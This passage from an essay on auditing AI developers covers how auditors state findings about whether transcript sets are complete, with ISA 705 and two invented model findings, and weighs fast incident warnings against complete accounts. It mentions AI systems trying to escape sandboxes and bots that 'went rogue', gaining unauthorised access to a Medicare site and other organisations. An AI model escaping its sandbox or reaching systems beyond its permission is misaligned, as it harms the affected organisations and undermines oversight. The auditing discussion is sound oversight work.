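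Whether a gap is material depends on the claim. A gap that barely affects a pass rate could still undermine a claim that the system never tried to escape its sandbox. Zhao's three verdicts don't cover materiality, so readers can't tell from "contradicted" alone whether a gap is trivial or serious.

ISA 705 also applies when a company restricts the audit after the auditor has accepted the work. The auditor first asks the company to lift the restriction, then raises it with those who oversee management, such as the board. If the possible effects are material and pervasive, the auditor should withdraw where that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. An auditor of an AI developer could follow the same steps if the developer stopped its cloud provider from releasing a log. The auditor should describe the restriction in the report, even if they agreed to it in advance, because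 readers need to know what the auditor could not examine.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding lapse when an important assumption no longer holds. A completeness finding might assume, for example, that the developer used only two cloud accounts. Brundage and colleagues would also let companies correct factual errors before publication without influencing the conclusions. The auditor can support this by recording each change the developer requested and the evidence for it.

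### Two model findings

The first finding below is for a claim that the evidence supports. All the details are invented.

> In our opinion, the supplied set contains a full transcript of every launch of checkpoint M-7 on suite S, release 2.1, that began from 1 to 14 March 2026 (UTC). The cloud provider sent us its log of 1,200 launches directly. We matched each launch to one transcript by run number, and the output token counts in the log and the transcripts agreed within 1%. We also made 50 test launches at busy and quiet times, and the log contained all of them. The developer trained M-7 on the provider's machines, and the provider's transfer records show that no copy left those machines. This opinion lapses if evidence of another copy emerges.

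Without the transfer records, the auditor could draw conclusions only about the logged launches. Even with them, the auditor can give reasonable assurance but not proof, because the transfer records could also be incomplete.

The second finding is for the same claim when part of the log is missing:

> We cannot determine whether the supplied set contains a full transcript of every launch of checkpoint M-7 on suite S, release 2.1, that began from 1 to 14 March 2026 (UTC). The cloud provider lost its log for 9 March from 14:00 to 18:00, and we found no other outside record of launches in those hours. The set contains 14 transcripts from that time, but there may have been other launches. Every launch that the provider logged in the rest of the period has a full transcript. A backup of the lost log would settle the question. We report the loss separately as a weakness in record-keeping, and we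 have no evidence that anyone caused it deliberately.

The auditor may be able to calculate the largest effect the gap could have. If the machines could run at most ten launches an hour, no more than 26 launches are missing, and they could change the pass rate by at most about two percentage points. A reader who only wants to know the pass rate might accept that uncertainty.

### Completeness and voluntary disclosure

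Demanding a complete account can delay a warning. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and then give Australian agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI sent its email about 30 days after discovering the Medicare access. During that time, the agency didn't know its website had a vulnerability.

Anthropic put speed first, and its public count of incidents was one too low. It identified three incidents on 24 July, notified its testing partner and began contacting the affected organisations three days later, and published its findings on 30 July. The organisations it reached could then start repairs. If Anthropic had first searched all 481 million transcripts, they might have learned of the intrusions more than a month later.

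A strict demand could also discourage companies from disclosing anything. A developer that volunteers its transcripts may receive a public finding of "undecidable", while a competitor that keeps its transcripts private receives no finding. This concern is reasonable, but nobody appears to have measured how often it changes a developer's decision. Without a duty to disclose, outsiders also can't put an incident in context. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, US congressman Suhas Subramanyam says he believes the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but can't know for sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily.

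Anthropic discovered the missed transcripts because it was preparing data for METR. The request for a fuller set revealed the fourth incident, so asking for complete data can also lead to disclosures that would not otherwise happen.

The best compromise is to separate the warning from the claim of completeness. A developer should notify affected parties as soon as it has credible evidence, and state what it has searched, what it has not, and when it will report again. Anthropic did part of this in July when it wrote that its post reflected its current understanding and that it would update it if details changed. If a clearly preliminary count later grows, an auditor should not treat it as a false claim. The developer should have to meet the full standard of evidence only when it claims to have reported every incident.

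A deadline for the follow-up report would stop a developer from calling its findings preliminary indefinitely. Regulators could also waive penalties for honest omissions in early notices, but keep them for notices that are knowingly false. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar safe harbour for good-faith auditing and safety research. But this protection does little about companies that never report, which is the strongest argument for making incident reports mandatory.
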